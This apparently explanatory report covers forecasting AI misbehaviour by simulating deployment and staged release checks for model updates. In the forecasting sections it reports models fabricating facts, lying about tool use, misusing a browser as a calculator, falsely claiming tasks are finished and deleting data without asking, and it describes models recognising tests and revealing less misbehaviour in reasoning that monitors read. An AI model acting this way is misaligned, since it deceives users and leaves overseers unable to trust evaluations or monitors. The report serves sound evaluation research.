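| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
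| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p by how improbable it made the outcome. If the grader flagged K of N real replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

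and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Its average score was slightly worse, however, so it had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common problems. Without fabricated facts it would have favoured the simulation, and without lying about tools it would have favoured the old rates more strongly.

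OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across all the releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that the simulation and simply reusing the old rates both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But the old rate is by definition a poor guide in those categories. A developer can't identify them before release, but can see where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the six categories where the two differed most, the forecast was more accurate in three and less accurate in three.

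The simulation's rate forecasts were slightly more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). By then, the team had corrected errors it found after seeing the outcomes, and it does not treat this result as confirmatory. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

The results for harassment show why the old model should go through the simulation too. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, but it scored only 37.6 in the simulation. The new model's forecast of 36.5 was therefore almost no change on a like-for-like basis, although it would look like a large fall if compared with GPT-5.2's real rate. The real rate rose by 13 per cent.

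### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one problem, and it was fairly common and already known to them. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release could not test whether the method catches new kinds before release.

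For GPT-5.4, the simulation suggested that calculator hacking had almost disappeared, but it had tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find out where such errors come from, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

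The first two rates come from the simulation. The first factor measures the effect of the conversation mix, and the second measures the difference between the simulated environment and the real product. If the forecast is 12, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 8 and the actual rate is 16, the factors are 1.5 (12/8) and 0.5 (8/16). They partly cancel, so the forecast is only a quarter too low.

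The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they say they have since fixed, was generating the replies with different software from the product's. That explanation would fit a problem involving a browser tool. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, but that figure is calculated and does not come from new forecasts with the corrected software.

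The conversation mix may matter more for other releases. The four models were closely related and had similar uses, but a new tool can prompt requests unlike any in old conversations. Using the latest conversations should help with ordinary changes in what users ask. OpenAI later replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content, and warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time.

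OpenAI does not expect these experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it still uses adversarial tests to look for rare, severe failures.

The forecast can also match the measured rate when the automated graders are wrong. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the two rates can match perfectly at half the true rate. For some categories, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to judge whether the model knew a claim was false. Those measurements would become less reliable if models stopped writing down that they knew this.

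### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether they came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests, 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated deployments. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

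A model may behave differently when it classifies a task as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of test tasks but misclassifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11 per cent of test tasks and 0.96 per cent of real ones. The misbehavior rate on real tasks would be almost nine times the rate measured in the test.

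A measured gain between two versions can also be false if the new version is better at recognizing tests and behaves better when it does. If the old version recognized only half the test tasks and the new one recognizes 99 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour can fall by four-fifths even if both versions treat users the same way. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model is careless in tasks it identifies as artificial.

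The detector's success shows that tests are easy to tell apart from real use, but not that the model noticed the difference while working or acted on it. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as deception. Such remarks appeared in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples from two groups of these tests, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations. They found none in tests of ability such as SWE-bench and AIME, so this evidence casts more doubt on scores for good behaviour than on scores for accuracy. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

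### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay than chats because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses.

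They tested this on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. A judge model compared the real continuation of each task with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, it picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

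The team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as well, so a different judge might still notice differences. A realistic response can also be wrong, for example if the simulator shows a program working when it would have crashed. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This tests the simulated environment, but not how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour.

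OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to the card, Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour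 in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour partly from that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct.

Apollo Research separately tested Astra in six artificial environments and found awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at maximum reasoning effort. Partly because of this awareness, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

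### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used the WildChat replays to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right in 63.9 per cent of comparisons. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

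*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The old conversations could reveal a new fault, since GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in deployment. But some errors were large, with the range covering 95 per cent of the forecasts extending to a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories linked to agents' work, such as false claims of having finished a task, than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work in which those problems arise.

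Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings almost matched. They suggest that both methods may mainly measure common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty, in which case the match would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order.

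### From misbehaviour to accuracy

OpenAI says in its announcement that deployment simulation "could be applied to simulate any deployment-time model property". That would include accuracy, but Williams and colleagues forecast only how often models misbehave. A model can stop lying about whether it finished its tasks without finishing more of them, so their results don't show that the method can forecast a gain in accuracy.

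A developer could test whether a gain holds up in deployment by having the model reply to the same past user messages before and after self-training, with experts grading the replies blind. The experts would then repeat the grading on real conversations after release. But a single reply is often not enough to show whether the user's problem was solved.

A study at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, comes closer to forecasting how well a system does its job. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents before release, using invented customers instead of replayed conversations. Language models played the customers and simulated the responses from the bank's tools. The simulator, Snowglobe, is made by Guardrails AI, where two of the researchers work.

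The study compared simulated and real results for four released versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. An automated judge applied five checks to each conversation, such as whether the agent verified the customer's information and whether it failed to reissue a card. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows the change in failure rate from each version to the next, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement. The basic simulator was a plainer set of prompts, included for comparison.

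| Change | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Basic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | +2.9 | +22.5 | −2.1 |
| Version 2 to 3 | −7.4 | −21.8 | −5.3 |
| Version 3 to 4 | −6.6 | −3.5 | +7.8 |

Snowglobe predicted the direction of each change correctly, but not the size. Its estimate was almost eight times the real change in the first case and only about half in the last. The basic simulator got two of the three directions wrong, so a simulator's design can matter a lot. Snowglobe's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, which Alcobaça and colleagues describe as high. But with only four versions, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

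The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. An agent that does well with them may still struggle with a customer who types four words and leaves out the card number. Because the simulator made up the responses of tools that change data, it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

Nubank then ran two A/B tests. In the first, the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with a new card-management agent than with the old card-delivery agent. The new agent's customer recommendation score was also 36.69 points higher. Nubank had used the simulation to choose among versions of the new agent, not to compare it with the old one, so there is no simulated gain to compare with these results.

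In the second test, Nubank replaced the new agent's language model with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which it had chosen after more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points, and the recommendation score did not change significantly. In the simulation, Qwen had left 22.6 per cent of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6 per cent for the existing model. But it had failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model, so the team revised Qwen's prompt to reduce those failures before the live test.

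Both live tests succeeded for Nubank, and simulation let the team try many configurations without exposing customers to the bad ones. But only configurations that passed the simulation reached real customers, so the live tests can't show how many good ones the simulation rejected.

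## Release checks and what each can detect

A developer can check a self-trained model in stages that bring it closer to users. The early checks expose no users to a bad model, but they resemble real use the least. Later checks measure what users get, with the risk that some of them receive a bad model.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked test set, opened once | Gains from lucky selection or from fitting the development tasks | Differences between the test and users' tasks | New tasks for each release decision |
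| Task-by-task comparison with the old version | Regressions behind a higher average | Regressions on kinds of task outside the set | Running both versions, several times per task |
| Test of the exact public build | Faults in prompts, settings, tools and serving software | Faults that need unusual conditions, such as a long pause | Repeating the test after every product change |
| Shadow run on real requests | Gains that shrink on the real mix of tasks | Users' reactions and the effects of the model's actions | Extra computing, and people to grade answers |
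| Small rollout | Crashes, delays and severe faults | Small losses of accuracy, rare failures | Harm to a few users |
| A/B test | The deployment gain, on the outcome it measures | Unmeasured outcomes and slow effects | Thousands of cases per version |
| Monitoring | Rare failures and changes in use | Harm that nobody records | Permanent logging and staff |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it ends the exposure | Harm already done | Keeping the old version in working order |

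### The locked test set

A test set is locked if the people and programs developing the model can't see its tasks or scores until the model is final. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for locked test sets in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on AI that manufacturers plan to keep modifying. FDA also asks manufacturers to write down the acceptance criteria before the test. If a modified device fails them, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the modification.

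The guidance allows another test if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the planned change. That is reasonable if, say, a broken camera spoiled the test images. But developers tend to investigate only failures, so they correct errors that lowered a model's score and miss errors that raised it. A surprisingly good score should therefore prompt the same investigation.

### How many cases a comparison needs

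Suppose the old version solves 60 per cent of cases and the new one 62 per cent. In an A/B test, each version gets different cases. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of cases needed per version is then

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the two chosen percentages. Here n is 7.85 × 0.4756 / 0.0004, or about 9,300 cases per version and 18,700 in all.

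The comparison needs far fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones, because a hard case is then hard for both. Only the cases on which the verdict changes affect the measured gain. If c is the share of such cases,

n = 7.85 × [c − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If verdicts change on 10 per cent of cases, with 6 per cent newly solved and 4 per cent newly failed, the developer needs about 2,000 cases and must grade 3,900 answers instead of 18,700. If 20 per cent of verdicts change, the number of cases needed doubles. Some changes are noise, like the 15 changed verdicts in 200 from the frozen Qwen model. Averaging several answers per case reduces this noise.

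If a test runs both versions on the same 200 cases and their verdicts differ on 10 per cent of them, it has about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of two points. Detecting a nine-point gain takes only about 440 cases per version, even in an A/B test.

### Non-inferiority and critical tasks

A developer often wants to show that an update has not made something worse. In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets a margin in advance, the largest loss it will accept, and the update passes only if the confidence interval for the change excludes a loss that large or larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough test will find none for almost any update.

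The FDA's guidance gives the example of software that monitors hospital patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. To pass, the new version must significantly reduce false alarms and keep its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original device's. The margin prevents the manufacturer from reducing false alarms just by making the device sound fewer alarms overall.

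Nubank's test of a new language model in its card-management agent shows why the margin matters. Alcobaça and colleagues report that the customer recommendation score fell by 1.21 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 3.97 to a rise of 1.55, and conclude that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction. The result would support that conclusion with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three, because the interval includes falls of up to 3.97 points.

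Narrower margins require many more cases. If the two versions are equally good and their verdicts differ on 10 per cent of cases, a developer needs about 2,000 shared cases for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a two-point margin, and about 7,800 with a one-point margin.

Small losses can also add up. Five updates that each lose one point could all pass a two-point margin and leave users five points worse off. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the last modified one. A chatbot developer could likewise compare each update with a fixed reference version, which would also help detect gradual drift like that which preceded ChatGPT's flattery problem.

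An average margin is not enough for tasks on which a single failure is serious, such as recognizing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage or leaving a customer's files intact. A developer may want to forbid any regression on these tasks, and can make that rule workable by rerunning each apparent regression, perhaps 20 times with each version, before counting it. This will usually distinguish a task that the new version fails half the time from one that it fails once in a hundred attempts. Without reruns, the rule would reject nearly every update. For example, a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each of 300 critical tasks will fail at least one of them in 95 per cent of test runs, even if the model has not changed.

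### The exact public build

The build customers get includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the default reasoning effort and the rules for shortening long conversations. As the Claude Code faults showed, a change to any of these except the weights can make the product worse while the model stays the same.

In another example, Alcobaça and colleagues simulated conversations and found that a serving configuration lacked a tool-call parser, the program that picks out a model's requests to use a tool. Without one, a capable model's request for a customer's delivery status never reaches the tool. A benchmark run in other software would not reveal the missing parser.

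A developer can isolate faults of this kind by running the new model on the same tasks in the laboratory's harness and in the public build. Development tasks are good enough for this because both runs use the same model, so any bias from training on those tasks affects both scores. The developer can then keep the locked tasks for measuring the gain. But the test has to include the conditions that trigger a fault, such as the hour-long pause that set off the Claude Code caching bug.

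### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the current version answers users while the new version answers copies of the same requests. Users never see the new version's answers. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* calls this traffic teeing.

A shadow run uses current requests, so it shows whether a gain holds on the real mix of tasks. Both versions answer the same requests, so a smaller random sample of about 2,000 is enough, and the developer doesn't have to copy all traffic. Experts can grade the two answers blind. Grading will probably cost more than computing.

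Like the replay of past conversations, a shadow run can't show how users would have reacted to the new answers.

Copied requests can also do damage when the software takes real actions. An agent that books a flight for a user would book a second one in the shadow run. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic could cause a billing system to charge real customers. The developer can replace tools that take real actions with simulated ones, as Nubank did, but this leaves the company's own systems untested.

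Even without actions, the two versions can affect each other through shared components. If the current version's request puts a result into a shared cache (a store of recent results), the copy will reuse it and finish sooner. Google warns that this makes speed measurements invalid.

### Small rollouts

A canary, as Google uses the term, is a small part of a service that receives a change for a limited time while the rest serves as the control. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 1 per cent (0.20 × 0.05) instead of 20 per cent.

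Sending only a small share of traffic to the new version protects users, but it also makes a fault harder to detect in the overall failure rate. An overall rate of 1 per cent may look like ordinary variation, so engineers have to record failures separately for each version. They also have to match the measurement period to the rollout. If a canary has run for 30 minutes and the monitoring software reports errors over the last hour, the report includes errors from before the change.

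Google advises against replacing the whole system at once and comparing results from before and after the release, because usage changes over time. For example, a Monday release would mean comparing Monday's requests with the weekend's, which may be quite different.

The canary can also affect the control's results. If the canary answers one message and the control answers the next, the canary's reply may have changed what the user wrote. For a chatbot, the simplest way to prevent this is to keep each user on one version throughout. A bad canary can overload a shared database and slow the control down too, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is. Google therefore recommends comparing both groups with a fixed standard as well.

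Standard canary measures, such as failed requests and waiting time, can detect language model faults that cause crashes or delays. They miss wrong answers that arrive promptly, because the server counts them as successes. Google suggests starting with a very small group and the clearest signs of trouble, then enlarging the group to check measures that need more data. For a language model, graded answers belong in those later stages.

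There is little published evidence on how many incidents small rollouts prevent. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that such rollouts can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns ordinary software, whose faults are easier to measure than a chatbot's mistakes.

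### A/B tests and when to stop them

An A/B test can use the same division of users as a small rollout, but it asks whether the new version is better and therefore needs many more cases. The earlier figure of 9,300 per version assumes that the cases are independent. Conversations with the same person are not, because that person tends to bring similar tasks and judge answers in a similar way. If each user contributes m conversations and their outcomes correlate at r, the required number grows by a factor of

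1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 27,000 conversations per version.

A test of user approval can mislead however many ratings it collects. With a few hundred ratings, it can easily miss a drop in approval. A much larger test solves that problem, but if only one conversation in a hundred gets a rating, collecting 9,300 ratings per version takes 930,000 conversations. The people who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. A more serious problem is that people can approve of worse answers, which was a weakness of OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o. Suppose an update raises approval from 70 to 73 per cent and lowers accuracy from 80 to 78 per cent. With 5,000 ratings per version, the rise in approval will probably be statistically significant, but the ratings won't show the loss of accuracy.

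Deciding when to end a test based on its results can also create a false gain. Suppose two versions are equally good, and a developer checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference is about 14 per cent, and with 20 checks it is about 25 per cent. Half of these false alarms will favour the new version. When the new version is better, stopping this way exaggerates the gain on average.

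The simplest remedy is for the developer to fix the number of cases before the test and judge the gain only after collecting them all. If waiting that long is impractical, the developer can plan several checks and require stronger evidence at each. With five evenly spaced checks, a significance level of about 1.6 per cent at each keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 per cent.

A developer can require less evidence to stop a test for harm than to stop it for success, because wrongly withdrawing a good update usually does less damage than leaving a dangerous one in use. The developer should write down both rules before the test starts. Otherwise, they could extend the test after a disappointing week or stop it after a good one.

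### Rare failures and monitoring

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials.

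Even a model that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. After one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 / n, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, 30,000 trials with no detected failures exclude only a rate of 1 in 5,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, since 30,000 variations on one request show little about other requests.

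A product with a million requests a day receives 30,000 in about 43 minutes, so monitoring after release can find failures that would be impractical to look for beforehand. But those failures may already have harmed people by the time they are found, and finding them still requires a way to distinguish failed requests from successful ones.

Indirect signs can help reveal a faulty release. The Claude Code bug that discarded the model's reasoning also prevented the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Tracking computing use per session for each version might therefore have revealed the bug before anyone measured the quality of the code. Anthropic has since promised "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less capable, during which it will observe a change before releasing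 it more widely.

### Official rules

US rules for medical AI already contain many of these steps. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans, reissued in August 2025, is not legally binding, but manufacturers do need authorization for the plan itself.

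Software can improve in ways that a plan doesn't cover. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains its patient-monitoring software to detect instability more reliably and finds that the software can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The same could happen whenever a self-training loop improves an ability that nobody planned to measure.

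Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. The plans are a useful model of release rules, but because so few devices have one, there is little experience to show how well they work.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency lists shadow deployment as one way to confirm that such a device works in clinical conditions. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any approach.

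The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs, which is a danger in any self-training loop. Changes that a provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't require a new one. Providers must also collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

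### Whether the checks justify the delay

These checks delay useful releases, and users keep the old version's faults while they wait. Some developers also release too often to run the full sequence. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer, for example, leaves no time for experts to grade thousands of answers. The checks can also miss rare failures. Even 30,000 trials without a failure can't rule out one that occurs once in 100,000 requests.

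Supporters of faster releases reply that a developer can quickly restore the old version if something goes wrong. They can also argue that small, frequent releases are safer than large, rare ones, and Google recommends them because a release with fewer changes is easier to diagnose and reverse. Slowing down can make releases riskier if developers respond by combining ten changes in one update.

How much a small rollout with a quick rollback reduces harm depends on whether the delay in stopping a fault comes from noticing it or from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a product with a million requests a day fails once in 10,000 requests, and engineers notice the fault after ten failures. Noticing it takes 2.4 hours at full release and two days with 5 per cent of traffic, but ten requests fail either way. If the engineers then need two more days to find the cause and decide what to do, the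 full release causes another 200 failures and the small rollout another ten. Google's arithmetic assumes that detection takes the same time in both cases, which is realistic for a fault that affects a fifth of requests but overstates the benefit of a small rollout when the fault is rare.

Rollback is also slower and less complete than one might expect. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to avoid causing new problems across the service. Claude Code users had the lower reasoning effort for over a month before Anthropic reversed it. In both cases, recognizing the problem took longer than fixing it, or at least longer than one would hope from a company with millions of users.

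Restoring the old model can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a deleted database, a leaked document or an injury to a patient who followed bad advice. Google notes that its calculation of the harm a canary release can cause leaves out incidents such as data leaks. For an agent that can cause such incidents, rollback isn't enough, and the developer also needs to limit what the agent can do and test it more before release.

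Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a medical device is released in return for more monitoring afterwards. That trade-off seems sensible for a tool that drafts a note for a doctor to correct, but much less so for one that prescribes drugs on its own.

A developer that releases several times a day could use automatic tests and a small rollout to check each version, then run a weekly shadow test with expert grading to compare the latest version with a fixed reference. The weekly comparison would come too late to stop a bad update, but it would measure the combined effect of the week's updates. Detecting a total gain of several points takes far fewer graded cases than detecting the fraction of a point that each update may add.
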